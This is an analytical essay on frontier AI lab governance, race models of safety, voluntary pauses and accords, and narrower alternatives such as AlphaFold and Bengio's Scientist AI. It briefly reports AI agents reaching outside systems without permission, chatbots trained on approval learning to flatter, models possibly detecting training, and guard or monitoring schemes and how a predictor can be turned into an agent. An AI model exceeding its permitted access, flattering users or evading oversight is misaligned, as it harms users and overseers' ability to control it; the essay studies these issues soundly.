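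The trustees cannot dismiss Dario Amodei themselves. They would have to elect directors willing to do so, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. They have not yet had a public confrontation with the company's management, so nobody outside knows how they would behave in one. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge to pause, and its legal form did not prevent this. The trustees may have thought that decision right, so their silence is not evidence of either weakness or strength.

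### Was it the money or the drafting?

One explanation for this history is that no legal form can hold an organisation to its mission once it needs outside capital. OpenAI gave up being purely a charity in 2019 because donations could not pay for enough computing power, and it removed the caps in 2025 as investors' deadlines approached. DeepMind could not leave the parent company that funded it. Astera needs no investors and can keep whatever structure it likes, but its budget is tiny compared with those of the leading laboratories. If building human-level AI requires enormous sums, the people who supply the money will set the terms.

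There is also good evidence for the other explanation, that the forms were badly drafted. OpenAI and its investors could loosen the caps between themselves, and OpenAI and Microsoft could delete the AGI clause. In both cases, the people the rule was meant to restrain could change it. Musk spent $38 million on a project whose founding promise was so loosely recorded that both sides could argue in court over whether it had been made.

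OpenAI tried to make two changes under the same financial pressure in its 2025 restructuring, which allows a rough comparison. It removed the caps on investors' profits, but had to abandon its plan to end the non-profit's control after talking to two attorneys general. The outcomes differed partly because officials can put a price on a claim to future profits and accept shares in exchange, while control is harder to replace. It also mattered that somebody outside the company had the legal power to object. This suggests that an outside enforcer can protect at least part of a mission when investors want to drop it.

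Experience outside AI also suggests that investors do not always prevail. The foundation behind Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of diabetes and obesity drugs, owns a little over a quarter of the company's shares but has about three-quarters of the votes, and the company has still attracted investors for decades. In October 2025 the foundation forced out the chairman and several other directors in a dispute over how quickly to change the board. Because that dispute was about business, it is weak evidence of whether a foundation would give up profits for its mission. Novo Nordisk could also fund much of its growth from its own profits, which no leading AI laboratory has yet managed.

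The better explanation combines the two. In every case the pressure came from the need for capital, and the legal drafting affected how much the organisation gave way. Anthropic could strengthen its arrangement by publishing the full trust agreement, filling every seat promptly and giving an outside body the right to sue if the trustees fail in their duty. OpenAI could give a majority of the foundation's seats to people who are not on the company's board. These changes would cost little, and investors would probably accept them, since those in Anthropic bought shares knowing they could not outvote its founders.

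Better legal drafting would still not give Anthropic the money for a long delay. On the day Anthropic listed its shares, Dario Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and would "not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). But The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts the company's commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, at about $895 billion, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and has since raised about $105 billion more. It could therefore afford to hold back a new model for some months, and perhaps for a year or two if existing products kept selling. If the delay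 lasted many years, it could not pay its bills, no matter who elected its directors.

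## Do careful builders make the outcome safer?

A laboratory could keep all its promises and still make the world more dangerous if its entry made rivals hurry. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic have argued that AI is safer if careful people build it, an argument that assumes this effect is small. Researchers have studied the effect with mathematical models of races, and the laboratories have now competed for long enough to provide some evidence.

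### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The most capable team usually wins when μ is high, but a weaker team can overtake it by taking fewer precautions when μ is low.

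A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Suppose all the teams take the same precautions, so that each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s · e more to it than letting a rival win. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the loss:

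s · e/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(e · n)

The model divides μ, the importance of capability relative to safety precautions, by the number of teams times e, their enmity towards each other. If the result is 1 or more, the teams take full precautions. When μ and e are both 1, two teams take half the full precautions, and the risk of disaster is 50%. The risk rises to 67% with three teams and 80% with five. If the two teams halved their enmity, they would take full precautions and the risk would fall to zero.

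Unsurprisingly, extra teams and extra enmity are dangerous, but the effect of information is less obvious. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to races with μ = 2.

| Risk of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
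| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Knowing each other's capabilities increases the danger, because a leading team that can see a rival close behind will take risks to stay ahead. When every team's capability is public, the leader's level of safety is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead in capability over the second team and e is the level of enmity between teams. At full enmity (e = 1), a team that leads by half a point takes only half the full precautions.

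There are exceptions. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when skill and enmity both matter little. Extra teams can also reduce the risk if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, for example, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five. Only weak teams take risks when knowledge is private, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

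All the teams in the model want the same things and differ only in skill, so even a careful, well-intentioned laboratory counts as one more competitor. It can still help by reducing enmity or by merging with another team. OpenAI has promised to help a careful rival that is about to succeed, which would have much the same effect as a merger. In the simplest version of the model, with μ and e equal to 1, a merger that reduced three teams to two would cut the risk from 67% to 50%.

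Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves a lot out. It assumes that every team has the same enmity, that a team knows a capability either exactly or not at all, that the first AI determines the whole outcome, and that precautions always slow a team down. A reader's comment on LessWrong's page *ai arms race* objects to the last assumption, since developers may need some safety just to make their systems effective in the real world. One example is a method for training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Dario Amodei, published in 2017. They meant it as safety research, and it later helped to make ChatGPT useful enough to sell.

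Later models add ways to change the teams' incentives. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the 2013 model to developers who promise to share any enormous profits. Such a promise should work much like lower enmity, because a team that gets part of the winner's profits has less reason to fear losing.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race with many rounds, in which teams share the income from AI in proportion to their speed. A team that ignores safety moves faster, but it earns nothing in any round in which it is caught. If ignoring safety doubled a team's speed, the team would take two-thirds of the income against a careful rival instead of half. Leaving aside the cost of precautions, it would earn more on average by ignoring safety only if the chance of being caught was below 25%, since 0.75 × 2/3 = 1/2. Information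 makes this race safer because it is about how teams behave, whereas in the 2013 model it was about how close they were to winning.

People in a simplified race experiment behaved roughly as the theory would suggest. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A careful newcomer might therefore encourage rivals to be safer by setting an example, but push them towards unsafe development by pulling ahead. Because the players were not running companies, the experiment is a better guide to the direction of these effects than to their size.

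Governments face a similar choice. People who want their country to race often treat this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that one side's decision to race makes the other more likely to race too, so restraint may be in a country's own interest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would leave less time for work on alignment, make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research, and encourage secrecy. Secrecy about capabilities is usually good in the 2013 model, but Armstrong and colleagues warn that it can prevent the trust that agreements need.

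### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that without a careful newcomer there is a 20% risk that whoever builds human-level AI first causes a catastrophe. A careful laboratory then joins the race. Its rivals hurry, and the risk if one of them wins rises to 23%. The risk if the newcomer wins is only 10%. All these numbers are invented. If q is the newcomer's chance of winning, the total risk is

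0.10q + 0.23(1 − q) = 0.23 − 0.13q

The total risk is below 20% only if the newcomer's chance of winning, q, is greater than 3/13, or about 23%. A newcomer with a 10% chance would raise the total risk to 21.7%, and one with a 50% chance would lower it to 16.5%. If four developers were equally likely to win, each would have a 25% chance, just enough for the newcomer to lower the risk.

Small changes in behaviour change the answer a lot. If competition lowered the newcomer's standards until its risk was 17%, the newcomer would need to win more than half the time to make the world safer. If its rivals copied its methods and their risk fell to 19%, it would make the world safer even if it never won.

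The example also assumes that only the first system matters. If the newcomer and a rival both built one, and either could independently cause a catastrophe, the risk of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.90 × 0.77, or about 31%. The newcomer would then add a danger without removing one, unless its system could protect people from the rival's. Amodei thinks it could, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) he describes well-directed AI as one of the best defences against AI built carelessly or used maliciously.

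### One careful laboratory after another

OpenAI was founded partly in response to DeepMind, and people who left OpenAI founded Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence. These attempts to have more responsible developers build AI have produced at least four new competitors.

The clearest sign that newcomers make others hurry came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google's management reportedly declared a "code red", and within ten weeks the company announced its own chatbot. Anthropic, which had held back its first Claude to avoid starting a rush, released it to the public in March 2023, when the rush was under way. Anthropic's restraint may have delayed the rush by a few months, but it also let OpenAI release a chatbot first.

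The race might have happened even without OpenAI. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and other companies had the money and computers to build on it. If OpenAI only made the race start sooner, the harm it did by joining depends on how useful the extra time would have been.

Amodei argues that Anthropic has improved its rivals' behaviour through what he calls a "race to the top". When someone turns down another company because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asks them to tell that company why. He says that after a few candidates do this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. The mechanism is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce, but the main evidence for it is the account of Anthropic's own chief executive, which reflects well on the company.

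There is some public evidence that careful builders influence other developers. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a comparable framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Governments were asking all three companies for such plans at the time, so it is hard to say how much Anthropic influenced the other two.

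Amodei accepts that a leading company has more influence over the others and also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz concludes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety practices. He considers even the best current practices badly inadequate, so he thinks the second race does not justify the first. He also points out that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees but thinks the effect is weaker.

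### The pledge Anthropic dropped

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards could not keep up with its models. In February 2026 it replaced the policy and dropped that promise. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

This is strong evidence that competition can weaken a careful company's standards. The new position also closely resembles the 2013 model, in which the leader's level of safety depends on the size of its lead. Anthropic could reply that a company that stops alone gives the lead to a less careful one. This is reasonable, but it was equally true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Anyone who relied on the promise when deciding whether to support the company learned that it would not hold when rivals were close.

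Some of Anthropic's staff share the worry. Singh reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the company in 2026, argued that competition could make it harder for developers to put safety first.

### Stopping alone

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had reached outside systems without permission, and both paused some of their training. In September OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. It later said it did so at "real competitive cost" and without knowing whether rival laboratories followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

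The pauses count in favour of careful builders, since a company that cared only about winning would have had less reason to stop. But the pauses followed failures at two companies whose founders had meant them to be more careful than their competitors. So a careful newcomer like the one in the invented example may not itself be much less risky than everyone else.

Anthropic's next delay came before any failure. Amodei disclosed in his November essay that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead.

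Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Its staff can still use the model for safety work during that time. Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every leading laboratory, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Anthropic's voluntary wait is presumably shorter partly because waiting alone could put it behind other laboratories.

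The same article, by a sceptical software developer, objects that no outsider saw the original training date or will see the new one. Anthropic also decides when its security is good enough and which research counts as safety work. It had already told prospective investors in October about a delay of more than a month. The delay is probably real, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic still released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first call to slow down, and Claude Fable 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing advanced models after the public calls for restraint.

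A larger sacrifice was Claude Mythos, which Anthropic held back from February to June 2026. Amodei wrote that the delay had probably lost the company much of a lead of several months. If he is right, Anthropic gave up a commercial advantage for safety in the same year that it dropped its pledge. It seems willing to make particular sacrifices but not to commit to them in advance.

### Asking everyone to slow down

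Because stopping alone puts a laboratory at a disadvantage, people at the laboratories have increasingly asked for a way to slow down together. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested an international mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on treaties that limited nuclear missiles. It said all the leading laboratories would have to take part and be able to prove that they had slowed. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that the call was genuine and thought Amodei wanted to continue at full speed.

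The following month 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing that research. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines.

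The letter supports one part of the case for careful builders. People who work at the frontier saw the danger early, and their warning carried weight because they were building the systems themselves. But the letter also admits that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that no individual actor was willing to stop unilaterally. If so, a careful company can do little on its own to change the overall pace, and influencing that pace was one of the reasons for having such a company.

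Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever the others did. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Companies would need government help with some of this, because competition law can forbid rivals from agreeing to slow down. He made the slowdown conditional on China not overtaking the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

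Amodei thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He believes researchers can learn enough from current models that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. This is a good argument for building up to the present point and then slowing down, but it would have been more convincing if he had said in 2023 how he would recognise when to slow down.

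Altman replied that he agreed and that OpenAI would also let in evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither endorsed the whole plan. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back a release protects the public from misuse but does not slow a laboratory that uses its unreleased model to build the next one.

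OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic on evaluators is the best recent example of a race to the top, because Altman made it in direct reply to Amodei. Evaluators could also make cheating less attractive in the repeated race by raising the chance that it is discovered. But Mowshowitz reports that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

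On 29 September executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It calls on each company to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the whole system. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that nobody can enforce the accord in court. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it doesn't create a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, and none of its four layers of oversight limits how fast a company may develop AI.

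Still, the accord includes a weaker form of the outside scrutiny that Anthropic had accepted 17 days earlier, and companies that had made no such promise signed it. That is some evidence that a careful company can raise the standard for others. Alternatively, the summer's incidents may have made some kind of agreement unavoidable, and the companies may have preferred a voluntary one.

OpenAI made its own proposal on 30 November, the day Amodei's second essay appeared. It wants limits on how far AI can exceed human intelligence, and a rule that developers must show they have adequate safeguards before passing each threshold of capability. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes OpenAI's explanation that shared standards would keep the more cautious companies from being at a disadvantage. OpenAI suggests measuring capability with perplexity, which indicates how well a model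 predicts text, alongside other tests, and has decided to publish its own perplexity figures over time.

Publishing the figures would help others check that OpenAI was respecting a threshold. But until there is a threshold, the figures mainly show rivals how far ahead or behind they are. In the 2013 model, this kind of knowledge makes teams take more risks. Reports from evaluators on each company's precautions would be safer to share.

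### No second history to compare

Amodei writes that Anthropic's record validates its strategy of making AI less risky overall than it would be if the company did not exist. Checking this would require knowing what the other laboratories would have done without Anthropic. They might have moved more slowly, or just as fast with fewer safeguards.

Comparing the companies doesn't show whether a careful builder makes the overall outcome safer. If Anthropic takes more precautions than xAI, that is evidence about Anthropic's own risk, not about its effect on xAI. If the race to the top works, rivals become more like Anthropic, so the difference between them shrinks just when Anthropic is doing the most good.

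The outcome of the race would not settle the question either, because a world with a 20% risk of catastrophe and a world with a 23% risk would both probably survive, and nobody could tell afterwards which one they had been living in. Smaller events are more informative, especially when a company does something costly that its rivals have not done and that no law or recent accident has forced on it. Anthropic's six-week delay may be such a case. If OpenAI or Google also delayed, that would support Amodei's argument, but if they used the six weeks to get ahead, that would support his critics' argument. By early December it was too soon to know.

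A person could think that founding Anthropic was a mistake and that closing it now would be another. In the invented example, rivals hurried when the newcomer arrived, but they might not slow down if it closed. If their risk stayed at 23%, the newcomer would reduce the total risk by staying, however small its chance of winning, as long as its presence didn't make them hurry even more. This argument doesn't justify starting another careful laboratory, because that laboratory has not yet made anyone hurry.

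## Could more limited systems bring the same benefits?

Laboratories that aim for human-level AI accept its dangers partly for benefits such as new medicines and faster science. If AI without full generality or autonomy could deliver most of those benefits, the case for building human-level AI directly would be much weaker. Developers could confine a system to one problem or design it to work with people instead of replacing them. They could also build a system with broad knowledge but no goals of its own.

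### A system for one problem

DeepMind's AlphaFold is the best-known success of narrow AI in science. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read a chain's sequence cheaply, but finding its shape with X-rays or electron microscopes can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the sequence.

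DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 protein shapes from a public archive that biologists had been filling since 1971, along with a much larger collection of sequences whose shapes nobody knew. Those sequences help because when two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one during evolution often goes with a compensating change in the other. Positions that vary together across related species are therefore probably close together. AlphaFold lines up related sequences, uses these patterns to estimate which parts lie near each other, and places the atoms in space. It then repeats the process to refine the result, and gives a confidence score for each part.

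The contest AlphaFold won in 2020 scores predicted protein structures from 0 to 100 by how many amino acids are close to their true positions. A score of about 90 is comparable to laboratory work, and AlphaFold's median was 92.4. Jumper and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2021 that its typical error in placing the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, which is less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best entrant's typical error was 2.8 ångströms.

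In 2022 DeepMind published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, nearly all those known to science, and let anyone use them for free. By late 2025 it counted over three million users. One group combined the predictions with microscope images to model most of the scaffold of the human nuclear pore, the large channel through which molecules enter and leave a cell's nucleus. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules, including many drugs.

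When DeepMind first ran AlphaFold on all human proteins, AlphaFold made confident predictions for only 58% of the amino acids, partly because many stretches of protein have no fixed shape. It usually predicts one shape even for proteins that switch between several, and it is less reliable about the effect of a single mutation. A drug designer who knows the shape of a target protein still has to find a molecule that works and test it on patients.

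A narrow system trained on examples needs a clear question, plenty of solved cases and a quick way to check its answers. Weather forecasting meets these conditions. DeepMind's GraphCast learned from 39 years of weather records, and in 2023 it beat the leading conventional forecast on about 90% of 1,380 measures. Alzheimer's research has no cured cases for a system to learn from. Narrow systems can therefore bring large benefits in some fields, but people have to find those fields and often spend decades collecting the data.

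### Systems that add to people's work

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson objects less to general AI than to AI that imitates people. His paper "The Turing Trap" (2022) distinguishes automation, in which machines do what people did, from augmentation, in which machines help people do more or do new things. He accepts that both can be useful but thinks researchers, companies and governments have too much incentive to choose automation.

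Brynjolfsson's argument about wages is about bargaining power. Suppose a translator earns $300 a day. If a machine can do the same work for $20, no client needs to pay her more than $20. If the machine instead doubles her output but can't work without her, together they produce $600 worth of translation, and she can ask for a share of the extra $300. She may not get much of it if every other translator has the same machine and clients don't want more translations. Workers who lose their economic bargaining power may also lose political influence, and then have no way to demand a share of what the machines produce. He calls this a trap because the people who could change it benefit from leaving it alone.

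He also argues that imitation is a modest ambition. If an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job of the time, people would have had plenty of pottery and free time, but none of the goods and services invented since. This is a good argument against machines that only repeat existing work, but a much weaker one against the AI Amodei describes, which would make discoveries of its own. The wage argument applies to both and becomes stronger as machines improve, because a machine that could do everything a worker does would leave the worker nothing to add.

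According to Brynjolfsson, American tax law encourages companies to automate because it generally taxes wages more heavily than income from capital. He compares two businesses that each make a billion dollars in profit, one with a thousand employees and one with none. Both pay corporate tax, but only the first pays payroll taxes and has employees who pay income tax. He wants governments to stop favouring the second kind of business.

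The best evidence for augmentation comes from "Generative AI at Work", a study by Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. They followed more than 5,000 customer-support workers as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. The workers resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and the less experienced gained most. But the assistant had learned from the conversations of the best workers, so it helped others by imitating them. The best workers gained little from it themselves, and the company could now give their skill to anyone, which is how Brynjolfsson expects workers to lose bargaining power.

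Whether a system helps workers or replaces them depends on how a company uses it as well as on its design. A general model can help a lawyer, for example, while a machine that only collects tolls can replace a toll collector. Brynjolfsson's argument does count against a goal like OpenAI's, which measures success by how much human work machines can do better than people.

### A system that predicts but does not act

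Yoshua Bengio wants to keep most of the intelligence of a general system and remove its goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose an AI modelled on an ideal scientist, who tries to understand the world without trying to change it. They argue that an AI can escape human control only if it combines intelligence, the ability to act and goals. Their Scientist AI would have no goals, and its only action would be to give probabilities.

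It would have two parts. The world model produces theories that might explain the data, in the form of statements about causes and effects, and weighs them by how well they fit and how plausible they were beforehand. The inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. If T is a theory, D the data, X a question with its context and Y a possible answer, the probability of Y is

P(Y | X, D) = Σ_T P(Y | X, T) · P(T | D)

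Suppose someone asks whether a new drug will damage the liver. Under one theory, weighted at 70%, the chance is 1%. Under another, weighted at 30%, it is 40%. A system that used only the likelier theory would report 1%, but the formula gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.40, or about 13%. The Scientist AI would therefore stay cautious as long as a theory that implied a high risk remained plausible.

Exact calculation over all possible theories is infeasible, so a neural network has to approximate it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a Predictor that can answer directly or use a second component, the Explainer, to suggest intermediate statements. For a mathematical conjecture, the Explainer might suggest a sketch of a proof, and the Predictor would estimate the probability that each step is true.

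One of the researchers' two safeguards against hidden goals concerns the training data. An ordinary language model learns to continue a text as its author might, so it can pick up the author's motives along with the facts. Scientist AI's training data would first be converted by software into records of who said what. If a web page claimed that a diet cures cancer, the record would state that a certain person made this claim on a certain date. Scientist AI would judge separately whether the diet works, treating the claim as only weak evidence.

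The other safeguard is that training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after it answers. A chatbot trained on users' approval may learn to flatter them. The Predictor would learn only from how well it explained a fixed set of data, so influencing people would earn it no reward. Its answers could still affect the world, as a published election forecast can affect how people vote. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues suggest asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the AI does not exist or has no influence.

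A further check would block dangerous answers. The system would estimate the odds of a specified harm with and without its answer, and refuse if answering raised the logarithm of the odds by more than a set threshold. If answering raised the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1%, the odds would rise about tenfold and their natural logarithm by about 2.3. A threshold of 1, which allows the odds to rise by a factor of about 2.7, would block the answer. The same check could screen the actions of other AI agents.

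The 2026 paper proves that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor if certain assumptions hold. It argues that a Predictor could cause a disaster only by underestimating the danger in many answers in a coordinated way, and that nothing in its training would push it towards this. If a disaster needed 20 particular underestimates, each with an independent 10% chance, the chance of all 20 would be 10⁻²⁰. But if one flaw could cause all of them, the chance might be as high as 10%. The proof therefore depends heavily on coordinated errors being rare. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a summary by the non-profit that Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, acknowledges that the case rests on assumptions and says the team has proposed experiments to test them.

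The proof also does not cover misuse of the system, honest mistakes, or larger agents built around the Predictor. It measures safety against the best prediction the data allow, so a danger missing from the data could still go unnoticed. The researchers specify what the software that separates facts from claims must achieve, but they have not finished an algorithm for it.

LawZero has made more progress on theory and funding than on a working system. Besides these papers, it has published a non-technical overview and an experiment in which language models could often identify where researchers had disturbed their internal activity. The experiment is relevant to whether a model might detect that it is in training, but it did not test Scientist AI. In early December 2026 LawZero said it was still developing the system. Canada and Germany had promised it up to C$300 million in September (LawZero,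 2026). The money will help pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. LawZero chose to be a non-profit partly to protect itself from government and market pressure, but resisting government pressure may be harder now that two governments are paying for much of its work.

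Other groups are trying to build safety in from the start. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a non-profit, wants developers to specify safety properties in advance and use mechanisms whose guarantees they can analyse before release. It contrasts this with testing a finished system for problems. Singh reports that Conjecture, a start-up, has explored limiting what a system can do and making it reason in steps that people can follow. RESI's approach could make powerful systems safer without making them narrow, so its success would help people who want superintelligence as much as people who want limited tools.

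### What general models have achieved

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence against relying on narrow systems. In 2024 two specialised DeepMind programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. A year later, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard.

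On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results, covering fields from number theory to theoretical computer science. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. Most came from one fixed procedure and used, on average, about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Nobody could have built a separate specialised system like AlphaFold for each of these questions, since many matter only to a few specialists.

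OpenAI published about half of the results without full verification, a company representative told Retraction Watch, as Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The independent mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release had not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a colleague found one paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

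The best-checked results are those translated into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) puts these at about 42% of the main results, or roughly 156 if each group has one main result. Lean does not check whether a result is new or important, and people still have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. Novelty is a concern because, according to Scientific American, experts found that two of ten results OpenAI had announced earlier used other people's ideas without proper credit. Even so, a large number of machine-checked proofs across many fields is strong evidence that one model can do work nobody planned for it. OpenAI has not named the model, so outsiders cannot judge how much special training in mathematics it received.

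The evidence from biology is more mixed. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A Copenhagen group told the *New York Times* that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, Claude may still have contributed something, but the discovery is poor evidence that a general model can replace a research group.

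Anthropic's protein designs are easier to assess because a laboratory tested them. Two Claude models designed proteins to attach to 15 chosen targets, with little human help after the first instructions. More than 20% of the designs worked overall, though the figure ranged from 90% for the best target to zero for the worst, according to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*. Adaptyv Bio, which ran the tests, says that in such work a general model plans the campaign, specialised models predict and design the proteins, and an automated laboratory makes the measurements. Claude therefore complements AlphaFold's successors here more than it competes with them.

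These achievements show the value of breadth more clearly than the value of autonomy. A mathematician can use a proof from a system that has no internet access and no plans of its own. Claude acted as an agent when it ran the protein campaign, but a scientist could have approved each step with a delay of only a few days. Bengio faces a difficulty, however, because today's leading models owe much of their skill to training that rewards successful results, and nobody has yet shown that a system trained in LawZero's way could match them.

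### Whether a limited system would stay limited

Turning a question-answering system into an agent can be easy. A user asks what a capable agent would do next to reach some goal, has a program carry out the answer, and feeds the result into the next question. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that this would work on Scientist AI, and that people could also ask it for help with weapons or propaganda. They propose using another copy of Scientist AI to block dangerous requests, and say that laws and good security would also be necessary. A thief who copied the whole system could presumably remove the block.

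LawZero is itself researching agents built on the Predictor. This makes sense if the alternative is agents built on a dishonest model. But Scientist AI would then be a safer component for agents, and no longer one of the best examples for the argument that people can do without them.

Limited systems may also lose customers to more autonomous ones. Suppose an assistant takes one minute to draft a report and a person takes ten minutes to check it. Making the assistant ten times faster cuts the total from 11 minutes to just over ten. An agent that nobody checks would take only one minute, even without the speedup. The better AI becomes, the more a company saves by removing the person. Bengio and colleagues accept that competition between companies and countries favours more autonomous systems, and conclude that only global coordination can solve the problem.

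Cost makes it harder for Scientist AI to keep up. Bengio and colleagues say that an AI guarding an agent must be at least as capable as the agent. LawZero's C$300 million is less than half of one per cent of what Anthropic has committed to pay within a year. The short-term plan is to adapt an existing frontier model as a guard, which would be much cheaper. But that model would have learned from human text and from rewards, methods that Bengio distrusts.

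Limited systems can sometimes succeed without winning in the market. Google paid for AlphaFold and gave its predictions away, and governments are paying for much of LawZero's work. Regulators could also require an independent guard on powerful agents, just as they require brakes on lorries despite the added cost. The market objection is therefore strongest where governments leave the choice entirely to companies.

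### Which benefits need human-level AI

A narrow system is often enough for scientific problems with good data and a clear test. AlphaFold delivered its main benefit without being able to hold a conversation, and a company that wanted only that benefit would have no reason to build AGI.

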